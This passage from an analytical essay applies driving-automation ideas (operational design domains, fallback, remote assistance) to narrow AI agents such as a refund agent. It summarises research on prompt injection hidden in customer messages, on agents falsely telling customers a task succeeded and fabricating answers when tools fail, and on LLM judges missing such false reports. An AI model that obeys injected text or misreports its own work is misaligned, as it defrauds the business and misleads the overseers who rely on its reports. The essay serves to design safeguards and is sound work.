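| Amount | Up to $100 per order and $200 per customer per month | Ordinary code |
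| Tools | Order lookup, refund payment and escalation, all working | Ordinary code |
| Data freshness | Order and payment records no more than 15 minutes old | Ordinary code |
| Model version | The model and instructions that the shop tested | Ordinary code, if the provider identifies versions |
| Subject | A refund for one order, with no injury or legal dispute | Judgement about meaning |
| Reason | Damaged, missing or wrong goods, as the shop's rules define them | Judgement about meaning |
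| Source of instructions | The customer describes a problem and doesn't try to reprogram the agent | Judgement about meaning |

Some rows have direct counterparts in driving automation. Hawkins, for example, includes the freshness of infrastructure data among the factors an ODD might cover. The rows for tools and model version fit less well, because under J3016 they would be parts of the feature rather than conditions around it. Hsu and colleagues also record an agent's model, tools and credentials as the deployment's identity, separately from the ODD. The shop can still keep tools and model version on the same checklist, since a change to either should stop the agent from starting work.

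Code can check most of the conditions, but the three that need judgement determine whether the case is a simple refund. The agent often learns what a case involves only partway through, so a careful deployer would repeat the judgement checks whenever the customer writes, and every check just before the agent pays.

Ordinary code should handle as many of these checks as possible, because its behaviour is easier to verify. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 groups of studies, similarly recommends that AI systems for transport leave hard constraints and safety fallback to independently verifiable systems or accountable humans. None of the 42 groups provided substantive evidence about robustness and failures.

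The company can replace more of the data-entry agent's judgements with code. It knows its suppliers, so software can match each invoice to a purchase order and reject any without one. The ODD could also require the supplier's date format to be on file, so that the agent wouldn't have to guess whether 3/4 means March or April. The shop can't do as much for its refund agent, because anyone may become a customer and describe a problem in any words.

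No such table will be complete. ASAM asks for a clear boundary on every listed attribute, but accepts that the list can never be exhaustive and that an ODD will not cover everything in the real world. The refund table, for example, has no row for a customer settling a dead parent's affairs. The shop could treat every unlisted circumstance as outside the ODD, but the agent would still have to recognise that this one was unlisted.

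### Cases that pass the checks in code

Suppose a customer's message asks for a $60 refund but also contains hidden text meant to redirect the agent (prompt injection). The account, order, amount and data can all meet their conditions. Only the condition about the source of instructions fails, and the hidden text is meant to mislead the same language model that has to detect that failure. Faded lane lines can also cause a car to make errors, but they are the result of wear, whereas an attacker wrote the hidden text to get past the agent's checks and can try again with different wording.

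Agents have performed badly on broad tests of this kind of problem. Bensalem and colleagues cite attack success rates above 84% on Agent Security Bench. On another benchmark, AgentSafetyBench, none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. They scored much lower for safe behaviour (30.4%) than for safe content (68.4%). Both benchmarks cover many kinds of agent, so these figures are not estimates for a refund agent with three tools.

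Results for specialised defences are more encouraging. According to Bensalem and colleagues, VeriGuard, which verifies an agent's policies in advance and monitors the agent as it runs, reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Another defence, Agent-C, forces an agent to follow formal rules about the order of its actions. It achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline tasks, which are similar to the refund agent's work. However, a misled agent could follow a rule such as "look up the order before paying" and still refund a lamp that did not arrive broken. Bensalem and colleagues also observe that neither defence addresses whether the current situation is valid for the agent, which an ODD is supposed to establish.

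A deployer might add a second language model to screen incoming messages, but this helps less if the two models are alike. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a single adversarial prompt could defeat several layers of defense built on the same model, and that even different leading models share much of their training data.

A case can also leave the ODD even when the user isn't hostile. Suppose a customer asks for $40 back on a faulty lamp and, after the agent finds the order, mentions getting an electric shock from the lamp. The language, amount and order type are unchanged, but the conversation now concerns an injury. The agent has to distinguish this from a harmless digression, such as a question about delivery times, much as a driving feature has to distinguish a brief gap in the lane lines from a long one.

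Such changes may be even harder to notice than the disguised exam questions in the tests by Lei and colleagues, most of which the single-purpose agents failed to recognize. This is because an injury from a lamp is closely related to a refund for the lamp, while the exam questions had no real connection to the agent's job.

Making an agent more cautious also makes it turn away more legitimate work. Suppose the refund agent matched the Mistral model in those tests, catching 76% of out-of-scope cases but also turning away a quarter of legitimate ones, and 200 of its 10,000 cases a month lay outside its ODD. It would escalate 152 of those 200 and miss 48. It would also escalate about 2,450 ordinary refunds, so roughly 94% of the cases that reached staff would be ones it could have handled itself. The agent would stay within its ODD fairly well but save the shop much less work than expected.

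The agent's own software can change as well. If the language model's provider updates it, the shop's written ODD stays the same, but the agent may now interpret "damaged" more generously or miss injuries it used to notice. No individual case would reveal this. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that their guarantees keep their structure after a model update, but that someone must estimate all the probabilities again from new runs. Hsu and colleagues would normally void a Profile after any model change that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. They also mention a stricter option, in which every Profile lapses after a set number of days unless renewed.

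Both remedies require the deployer to know that the model has changed, or at least to retest on a schedule. This is easier for robotaxi operators. Waymo owned all the freeway-capable cars it recalled in 2026, so it could identify them from its own records of the software on each one. A shop that rents its model depends on the provider to identify each version and to keep the old one available during retesting. Banks can't simply rely on their existing procedures for checking models either, because, as Hsu and colleagues note, guidance from US federal banking agencies in April 2026 placed generative and agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management.

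Changes have larger consequences on shared platforms. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. A faulty tool or overly broad credentials on such a platform would affect every agent that uses them, including the narrow ones. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform, which sets a ceiling on what any agent there can do. If that ceiling fails, the Profile of every agent that depends on it becomes void.

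### Limits that work without detection

Defenders of the driving comparison can reply that the refund agent doesn't need to recognise every bad case, because its tools and caps limit the damage. If the payment software stops at $5,000 a day across all customers, no message can make the agent lose more than that, even if it fools the language model. Hsu and colleagues recommend several such controls, including minimal credentials, caps on the size and frequency of transactions, and leaving out dangerous tools. Judging by the type of action alone, they regard a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

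This reply is largely right about money, if the caps apply to totals as well as single refunds. The caps do less to limit what the agent says or discloses. Hsu and colleagues rank actions partly by how easily someone can undo them, and they class messages to customers as hard to reverse and movements of funds as irreversible. The refund agent does both, even with only three tools. If its lookup tool can open any order, the agent could also reveal one customer's address to another, and no limit on payments would prevent that. The shop would have to restrict the tool to the logged-in customer's orders.

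Caps also don't enforce an ODD. They resemble a speed limiter, which makes a crash less severe but can't detect whether a car is on a closed road. The refund agent could stay under every cap while mishandling injury claims for weeks.

### When a car drives into a closed road

Another reply is that driving features also operate outside their limits, so it would be unfair to demand perfect detection from an agent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes several examples from Waymo's freeway service that spring. One Waymo car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco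 Bay Area. Waymo attributed this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles, and by 29 June it had updated the software on all those capable of driverless operation. Public freeway rides began to return in late July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it starting on 11 November. The order applied only in California, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From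 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

Whether the cars left their ODD depends on how Waymo defined it. J3016 allows either possibility, since one of its examples excludes freeways under construction while another describes unexpected roadworks inside a vehicle's ODD. The recall report doesn't mention the ODD. If construction zones were outside it, the cars failed to enforce their limits; otherwise, they failed at ordinary driving. If an agent mishandled an unusual refund, its deployer would face the same ambiguity, and a written ODD would help settle whether the agent should have taken the case.

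These failures were probably rare. The recall report lists 13 specific incidents for April and May, while Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes the company's figure of more than 10,000 trips through construction zones a day. That figure doesn't separate freeways from other roads, so we can't use it to calculate a failure rate for freeways. The November incidents show that the summer's software update had not solved the problem.

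The episode supports the claim that nobody should hold agents to a standard of perfect detection that cars don't meet. Waymo responded by improving its advance information about planned construction, so cars can look up some construction zones instead of having to recognize them. It also made cars slow down as soon as they detect that they may be in a construction zone. A shop could copy both measures by keeping a list of recalled products and sending all cases involving them to staff, and by lowering the agent's refund cap whenever a conversation seems unusual.

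The comparison is weaker for shrinking the ODD after a failure. Waymo could withdraw from freeways altogether, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A map shows which roads are freeways, so software can enforce that restriction with little judgement. The shop could do something similar if its agent kept mishandling electrical goods, because the order record shows what the customer bought. It could not keep the agent away from messages with hidden instructions in the same way, because the agent would first have to recognise them. Short of taking the agent out of service, the shop would have to remove some of the agent's tools or have a person approve its payments.

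## Fallback: whether an agent can stop safely

When a refund agent leaves its ODD or loses one of its tools, a customer may be waiting and a payment may be only partly arranged. J3016 separates Level 3 from Level 4 by what the system does at such a moment.

### Driving and falling back as separate abilities

When a relevant failure or an exit from the ODD calls for fallback, a human can either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Under SAE International's definitions, an automated driving system has only the second option. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to its depot.

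A request to intervene is a Level 3 system's alert to the fallback-ready user to take over promptly. The system then has to keep driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. SAE International doesn't use the term for the alert that a Level 4 car gives before the freeway ends, because that car doesn't depend on the user responding.

A failure mitigation strategy is a last resort for when fallback fails. If a traffic jam clears and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature prompts the user to take over, but the user does nothing, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. It may do the same if a Level 4 system loses its main and backup power. SAE International attributes this stop to the vehicle, not to the driving system, and doesn't count it as reaching a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 feature therefore doesn't become Level 4 just because its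 vehicle can stop this way.

SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate functions because a system can be able to perform one but not the other. Fallback often begins when the system loses something it normally relies on. A car with a broken radar has to reach the shoulder without it, perhaps at reduced speed or briefly outside its ODD. A Level 3 system may drive well within its ODD and still be unable to do this.

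Agents can have the same gap. A refund agent could decide every case correctly and still have no way to stop cleanly when the payment service goes down during a refund. If the language model is unavailable, the agent can't write the customer an apology, so ordinary code has to save the case and send a standard message.

### The test between Levels 3 and 4

Level 3 and Level 4 driving automation differ in whether safety depends on a human responding in time. A feature that relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3. A Level 4 feature may still leave much of the work to people, such as driving the rest of the way home from the freeway, as long as the car can wait safely until they take over.

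Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for $250. The agent pays nothing, saves the conversation, tells the customer that a person will decide, and puts the case in a queue. If the staff don't look at it until tomorrow, the customer may be annoyed, but the shop's money and records are unchanged. This agent is closer to Level 4, even though a person decides and finishes the work. Now suppose the agent has also ordered a $250 replacement and flagged the case so that someone can cancel the parcel before the warehouse ships it at five o'clock. That agent is closer to Level 3, because the parcel will ship if nobody responds in time.

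An agent's escalation rate is therefore a poor guide to its level. An agent can escalate 40% of its cases and still pass the Level 4 test if those cases can wait in a queue without harm. One that escalates only 1% fails if it needs an answer within minutes. How quickly staff answer is a separate question, and robotaxi fleets provide some evidence on it.

Unlike the three earlier scales, the autonomy tiers in the Agent Reliability Profiles of Hsu and colleagues include fallback. At tier T3, a person takes over when the system requests it. Their example of T3 is an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates any alert involving a restricted security. At T4, the system puts itself into a defined and tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards. They point out that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

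The refund agent whose cases can wait in a queue without harm could fit either tier, since it hands the case to a person but has already reached a safe state. Under the J3016 test, it belongs in the tier for agents that reach a safe state on their own, because nobody has to respond by a deadline.

### What a safe stop takes in software

An agent can reach something like a minimal risk condition only if it notices the failure, halting does little harm, and it leaves no change half-finished. Half-finished changes are hardly a problem for cars, because a car that stops halfway through a lane change is still in one place. But an agent issuing a refund may have to update an order database, instruct a payment provider and email the customer, and it may have done only one of these when it stops.

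Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and four of their methods apply here:

- An all-or-nothing transaction groups several changes so that a database keeps either all of them or none. If the power fails after the agent has marked an order as refunded but before it has adjusted the month's revenue, the database undoes the first change when it restarts. This works well inside one database but seldom across the systems of different companies.
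- An operation that is safe to repeat has the same effect however many times the agent sends it. The shop attaches a unique reference to each refund, and the payment provider ignores a second request with the same reference. This matters when the connection drops before the provider confirms, since the agent can't tell whether the money has gone.
- A compensating action cancels a completed step by adding another one. For example, an accountant cancels a wrong invoice with a credit note.
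- A hold delays a step that nobody can undo. A refund might stay pending for an hour, during which the agent or a clerk can cancel it.

Without the second method, even a simple retry is risky. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tried sending every tool call twice as a defence against faulty tools. On one benchmark, this caused an average of 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run.

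Hsu and colleagues count a hold, or a trade within its cancellation window, as partially reversible, unlike a completed payment. They count a draft for a person to review as fully reversible. A careful deployer would therefore have the agent do the reversible steps before it pays a refund. The agent should tell the customer that the refund is on its way only after paying it, since the message can't be taken back once the customer has read it.

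With these methods in place, stopping is often easier for an agent than for a car. A Level 3 car has to keep driving at speed until its user, who may be watching a film, takes over. A refund agent can stop within milliseconds, and a customer who is typing may not notice.

### A batch that stops at invoice 213

Suppose the data-entry agent starts on 400 invoices overnight and stops at number 213 because the accounting system has begun returning errors. The ledger now has a supplier and a date for invoice 213 but no amount.

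If the whole batch is a single transaction, the system removes everything, including 212 good entries. The ledger is clean, but the agent has to start again. If each invoice is its own transaction, the system removes only the partial entry for invoice 213, which leaves 212 invoices entered and 188 still to do. A log records which invoices have been entered. Because the system rejects any second entry with the same supplier and invoice number, someone could run all 400 again without creating duplicates.

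The 212 entries also have to be held back from payment. If the agent marks them as unapproved, the automatic payment run at 6 a.m. skips them and nothing has gone wrong by the time a clerk arrives at nine, so the agent passes the Level 4 test. If an agent equally good at reading invoices marks entries as approved when it makes them, and uses a wrong bank account for invoice 90, somebody has to intervene before six.

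Not every problem should stop the batch. If invoice 213 is illegible, the agent can set it aside and go on to invoice 214. A problem that began earlier is more awkward. For example, the list of suppliers might have failed to load at invoice 180, and the agent might have guessed the next 33 suppliers before anything returned an error. The ledger would then be stable and have no partial entries, but 33 of its entries might be wrong.

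Regular checkpoints limit this kind of damage. In the three-layer architecture of Bensalem and colleagues, the operational layer sets which tools an agent may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. A check after every 50 invoices would have stopped the agent at number 200, with 21 doubtful entries, if the check could detect the missing list.

### When stopping or waiting does harm

A manoeuvre meant to make a car safe can injure someone. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which also hit her. According to NHTSA's consent order with the company, the Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed a recall that November because, as NHTSA summarises it, the software could make a car try to pull over out of traffic after a collision when it should have stayed where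 it was.

Pulling onto the shoulder is one of SAE International's examples of fallback, but it was the wrong choice with a person under the car. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a stopping manoeuvre can be unsafe, and that one which ignores the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Braking in a straight line isn't a reliable alternative, because it could endanger the traffic behind. Several of the same researchers reached that conclusion in earlier simulations of a remotely driven car losing its connection on an urban road. They also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because the least risky option may still be riskier than people accept.

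An agent's recovery routine can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the data-entry agent responds to any error by deleting everything it entered that night. If a clerk in another time zone has already corrected some of those entries, the deletion destroys the corrections too. Just as a car has to check its surroundings before it performs a fallback, the agent has to check whether the entries have changed before it deletes them. If it can't check, it may be better to stop and leave the entries as they are.

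Waiting can also do harm. If a customer writes that a lamp from the shop is smoking, putting the case in tomorrow's queue does not achieve a stable state. The shop could prepare a fixed message telling customers to cut the power and call the emergency services if there is a fire, which would make waiting less dangerous. Without that message, safety depends on staff reading the case quickly, so the agent fails the Level 4 test. Excluding injuries and fires from the ODD doesn't solve this, because leaving the ODD is one of the two events that call for fallback.

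Defenders of the driving comparison can point out that stopping a car can also do great harm, for example when a robotaxi breaks down while taking a passenger with a heart attack to the hospital. But SAE International defines the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash, so a car parked safely on the shoulder has reached it whatever happens to the passenger. No single harm defines a safe stop for agents, so the claim that halting does little harm means little until the deployer has listed which harms count.

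*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for weighing the costs of AI systems, offers one way to make that list. It separates failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from those that can only be ranked by severity, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. Failures of the first kind count toward an expected cost, while each of the second kind gets a hard upper limit on its probability. A shop could accept that pausing its agent delays some refunds, at a known cost per day, but set a separate limit on how often a customer in danger may go unanswered.

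The effects of an agent's mistakes can also keep spreading after it has stopped. If the data-entry agent records an invoice twice, the finance team's cash forecast includes the extra amount, the payment run may pay the supplier twice, and the next tax return may claim too much. A credit note corrects the ledger, but not the forecasts, payments or tax returns already based on it. Hsu and colleagues class regulatory filings as irreversible actions with legal effect. A stopped car can cause further crashes too, but they happen around the car, where people can see the cause.

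The best way to keep errors from spreading is to hold new work where other systems can't use it yet. The company could keep each night's entries in a separate area until they pass a check. Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar separation for customer support, where an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check.

### Errors that trigger nothing

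Any fallback needs a trigger. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to react to a burst tyre even if the car gives no alert, because the user can feel the car pull to one side. A wrong date in a ledger gives no such cue. This is probably the most serious objection to applying fallback to agents, since even an agent with excellent methods for stopping won't use them if nothing seems wrong.

Spot checks by people help less than one might expect. Suppose 8 of the 400 invoices are wrong and a clerk checks 20 at random. The probability that the clerk misses all eight errors is 380/400 × 379/399 × ... × 373/393, or about 66%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the clerk would need to check 124 invoices, nearly a third of the batch.

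Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these, the agent told the customer it had done the job. One agent, for instance, said it had refunded $686, but the database contained no refund. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed over to a person, and the rest were unclear.

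False reports made up a little under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, or about one in ten of all conversations in those domains. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they made up only 3% of failures. Advani treats the possible link between independent checking and fewer false reports as a hypothesis worth testing, because only one of the three domains allowed such checks. The share of false reports also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen reasoning model, and newer models may do better.

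A second language model is poor at detecting when an agent falsely reports success. Advani used five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and none did much better than chance at separating false reports from real successes. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for review, the best judge found 13% of the false reports. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72%, although half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. The judges tended to rate a task as complete when the agent's closing message was confident, but an agent can write the same message whether a refund succeeded or failed.

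In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers made agents' tools fail on purpose. Depending on the setup, the agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of the affected runs and confidently made up an answer in 6% to 26%. They usually did so because they accepted bad data when they first received it, before any retry. A rule such as "stop after three failed attempts" would not have caught this, because the agent never registered a failed attempt.

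An agent can also go wrong without any tool failing. In April 2025, a support bot for the code editor Cursor told customers that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then explained publicly that no such policy existed and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. Nothing had prompted the bot to escalate, since the question was an ordinary one, and the company responded only after customers complained.

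### Whether agents know when to escalate

If an agent does have doubts, it should weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of someone's time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for this. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the labour cost of an escalation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should act only if p is above 1 − c_l/c_w. If a wrong refund costs the shop $50 on average and a clerk's review costs $5, the refund agent should escalate whenever it is less than 90% sure.

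To find out what thresholds models use in practice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make yes-or-no predictions based on records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In the main tests, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. This let the researchers estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

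GPT-5-mini usually acted on its own once a decision was about 53% likely to be right, while Llama 4 Maverick's threshold was about 92%. Given a refund decision that was 80% likely to be right, GPT-5-mini would usually pay and Llama 4 Maverick would usually ask a person. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident about their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

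Some remedies worked well. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% when it also had more time to reason. A small Qwen model improved from 62% to 79% with both changes but barely improved with either alone. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it chose correctly almost every time. But its prompt included the accuracy figure, and without that figure its score fell to about 84%. A refund agent seldom receives such a figure, and it has to judge a whole conversation instead of a single prediction.

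Narrow agents can do better when developers design them around the handover. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right help. Its handover precision and recall were both above 90%, so fewer than one in ten handovers were unnecessary, and it missed fewer than one in ten cases that needed a person. This is much better than one would expect from the off-topic tests of general models. It is good enough for refund disputes, but perhaps not for customers reporting a smoking lamp.

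The language model doesn't have to decide when to escalate. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can flag a possible handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. The rules use counts of clarifying questions and requests for a person. A shop could set such a rule to hand over after the third clarifying question, however confident its agent was.

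### Checks that don't depend on the agent's judgement

The strongest reply to the objection about silent errors is that narrow work can be checked automatically. An agent that does one job produces one kind of result, and its deployer can often specify what must be true of it.

Dip and colleagues tested this idea on services that ignore part of a request and return a plausible but wrong number. Suppose the data-entry agent asks how many of 400 invoices came from one supplier, and the service ignores the supplier's name and answers 400. A second query can ask how many came from all other suppliers. The two counts should add up to 400, but if the service ignores the name again, they add up to 800, and the software around the agent can detect the error.

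With no such check, agents built on seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74% of runs with a fault. When the software ran the check but only warned the agent, 70% of answers were still wrong. The agents often mentioned the warning but reported the number anyway. When the software withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on tasks without faults. For three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, wrong answers fell from 70% to 0.5%.

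The agents achieved this mostly by stopping. Their correct answers in the faulty runs also fell, from 16% to 2%, because they usually replied that they couldn't determine the number. This is a good result for fallback, since a person can take over the case when an agent admits it has no answer. Dip and colleagues also tried software that repaired wrong numbers automatically. This more ambitious form of recovery was more dangerous, as it was with the Cruise car. On 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, the software returned more correct answers than the version that withheld numbers (79 against 41) but also more wrong ones (102 against 53), and it marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

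An agent can also check its own work if it measures the result instead of rereading its plan. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents carried out tasks in computer-aided design software. When they had to measure the finished object before declaring success, silent failures fell from 22 to 5 in 156 attempts.

For invoices, the traditional check is to reconcile the totals. If suppliers' statements for the month add up to $812,400 and the agent's entries add up to $811,500, the batch stays on hold until someone finds the missing $900. This catches a lost invoice, a duplicate or a misread amount far more reliably than checking a sample of 20. It can't catch an invoice in the wrong expense category, which leaves the total unchanged, or two mistakes that cancel out. The comparison figure also has to come from a source other than the agent, because a total based on the agent's misreadings will match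 its entries.

Deployers can only write checks for errors they have thought of. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one personal-assistant system in daily use from March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, yet people found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at its output, while most of the checks reported no problem. In the failures Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error message into fluent, plausible text for the user. This is a single system with many different jobs, and a narrow agent should be easier to cover, but even thousands of checks did not guarantee that failures would be caught.

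The refund agent can use some checks of this kind. Ordinary code can wait until the payment provider confirms the payment before telling the customer that a refund is on its way, and it can block the agent from making that promise in its own words. This would prevent many of the false reports that Advani found. But no total shows whether a lamp arrived broken. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who receives money by mistake has little reason to.

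## Remote support: what robotaxi fleets show about supervision from a distance

One objection to comparing AI agents with cars is that people seldom supervise agents live. Defenders of the comparison reply that nobody has to watch the road for a robotaxi either, because the operator's remote staff help when a car signals for it. The strength of this reply depends on what those staff can do and what happens to the car while it waits for them.

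### Advising a car, driving it and taking over

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when an event calls for it, so that the trip can continue. In one example, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant may also suggest a path around roadworks or revise the car's goals, but the car does all the driving.

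In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the system. SAE International doesn't count this as driving automation. It also avoids the term "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

A remote fallback-ready user has the same duty as the person in the driver's seat at Level 3. If a driverless Level 3 car meets a crash scene where police are rerouting traffic, the remote user becomes a remote driver and drives it through. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a telephone ring, which people can do without monitoring the telephone. The user must also notice a burst tyre without an alert, which is harder from an office because they can't feel the car pull to one side.

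A feature that ever needs such a person is Level 3, while one that only receives advice can be Level 4, provided it can stop safely when no advice comes. A feature can also be Level 4 if someone drives the car remotely only after it has stopped safely by itself. In SAE International's example, a campus delivery vehicle breaks down and parks at the roadside, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard.

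A refund agent could receive all three kinds of help. A clerk who looks at a photograph, tells the agent that the lampshade is cracked and lets it finish the case is giving remote assistance. If the clerk takes over the conversation and makes the payment, that is closer to remote driving. A clerk who has to cancel a replacement parcel before it ships at five o'clock is in effect a remote fallback-ready user, even if the shop hasn't told them they have that role.

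### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave the clearest answer about what happens when nobody responds. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an unanswered request should not affect the truck's safety, and that the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's remote staff can only advise and cannot steer or brake a truck, even in an emergency.

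The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures that Senator Edward J. Markey's staff obtained through follow-up questions and published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and office, not including the time a person needs to answer.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed |
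| May Mobility | Advise, or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path; direct the car to a safe stop | 300 ms to the office, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path or nudge it; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | 150 ms from US offices, 250 ms from abroad |
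| Zoox | Advise or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that acknowledges remote driving. Its staff may take direct control only when a car is stationary or nearly so and other measures have failed. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to roll forward at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

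Both tools apply to cars that have already stopped, like the delivery vehicle in SAE International's example. But that vehicle had parked itself out of the way. If a car stops in a fast lane and its safety depends on an employee moving it, the case for calling it Level 4 is weaker.

Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all described cars that can reach a safe stop without a connection to remote staff. The companies have an interest in describing their designs this way, and their letters contain no test results. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a car must rely on remote staff in difficult situations if it stops operating when it loses contact with them. This is a fair point about finishing the trip, but Level 4 requires only a safe stop.

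Markey's staff also worry about delay, because a car might act on outdated advice. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo replied that its cars avoid collisions without remote help. If so, a network delay of a tenth of a second matters much less than the seconds a person needs to look at the scene and answer.

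### About 43 vehicles for each person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles and, on average, 34 rides an hour for each person on duty.

Waymo doesn't ask its remote staff to supervise cars as a Level 2 driver does, which nobody could do for 43 cars at once. When a car sends a request, software assigns it to a free employee certified for that type of request. The employee is typically in contact with the car for only seconds, and their next request comes from another car. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate team of senior staff in the United States responds to collisions and talks to the police.

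The ratio is strong evidence that nobody watches each car continuously. It is much weaker evidence of how far the cars depend on people, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo's published figures are compatible with either one request per ride or five. If each request took 20 seconds to answer, an employee would spend about 11 minutes of every hour answering requests at one per ride. At five per ride, it would be 57 minutes, and a small disturbance would be enough to create a queue.

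The number of requests could be misleading by itself. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, and software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders can't check them without knowing how many requests a person answered and how many of those answers changed what the car did. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Because these are shares, they show that the reasons for requests changed, but not whether requests became less frequent.

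Waymo's fleet has grown since February, reaching 4,488 driverless vehicles by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. If 70 people still covered the whole fleet, each would have about 64 vehicles, and keeping the February ratio would take about 105 people. The fleet totals include parked and charging cars, so the number driving per employee is lower.

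### A wrong answer about a school bus

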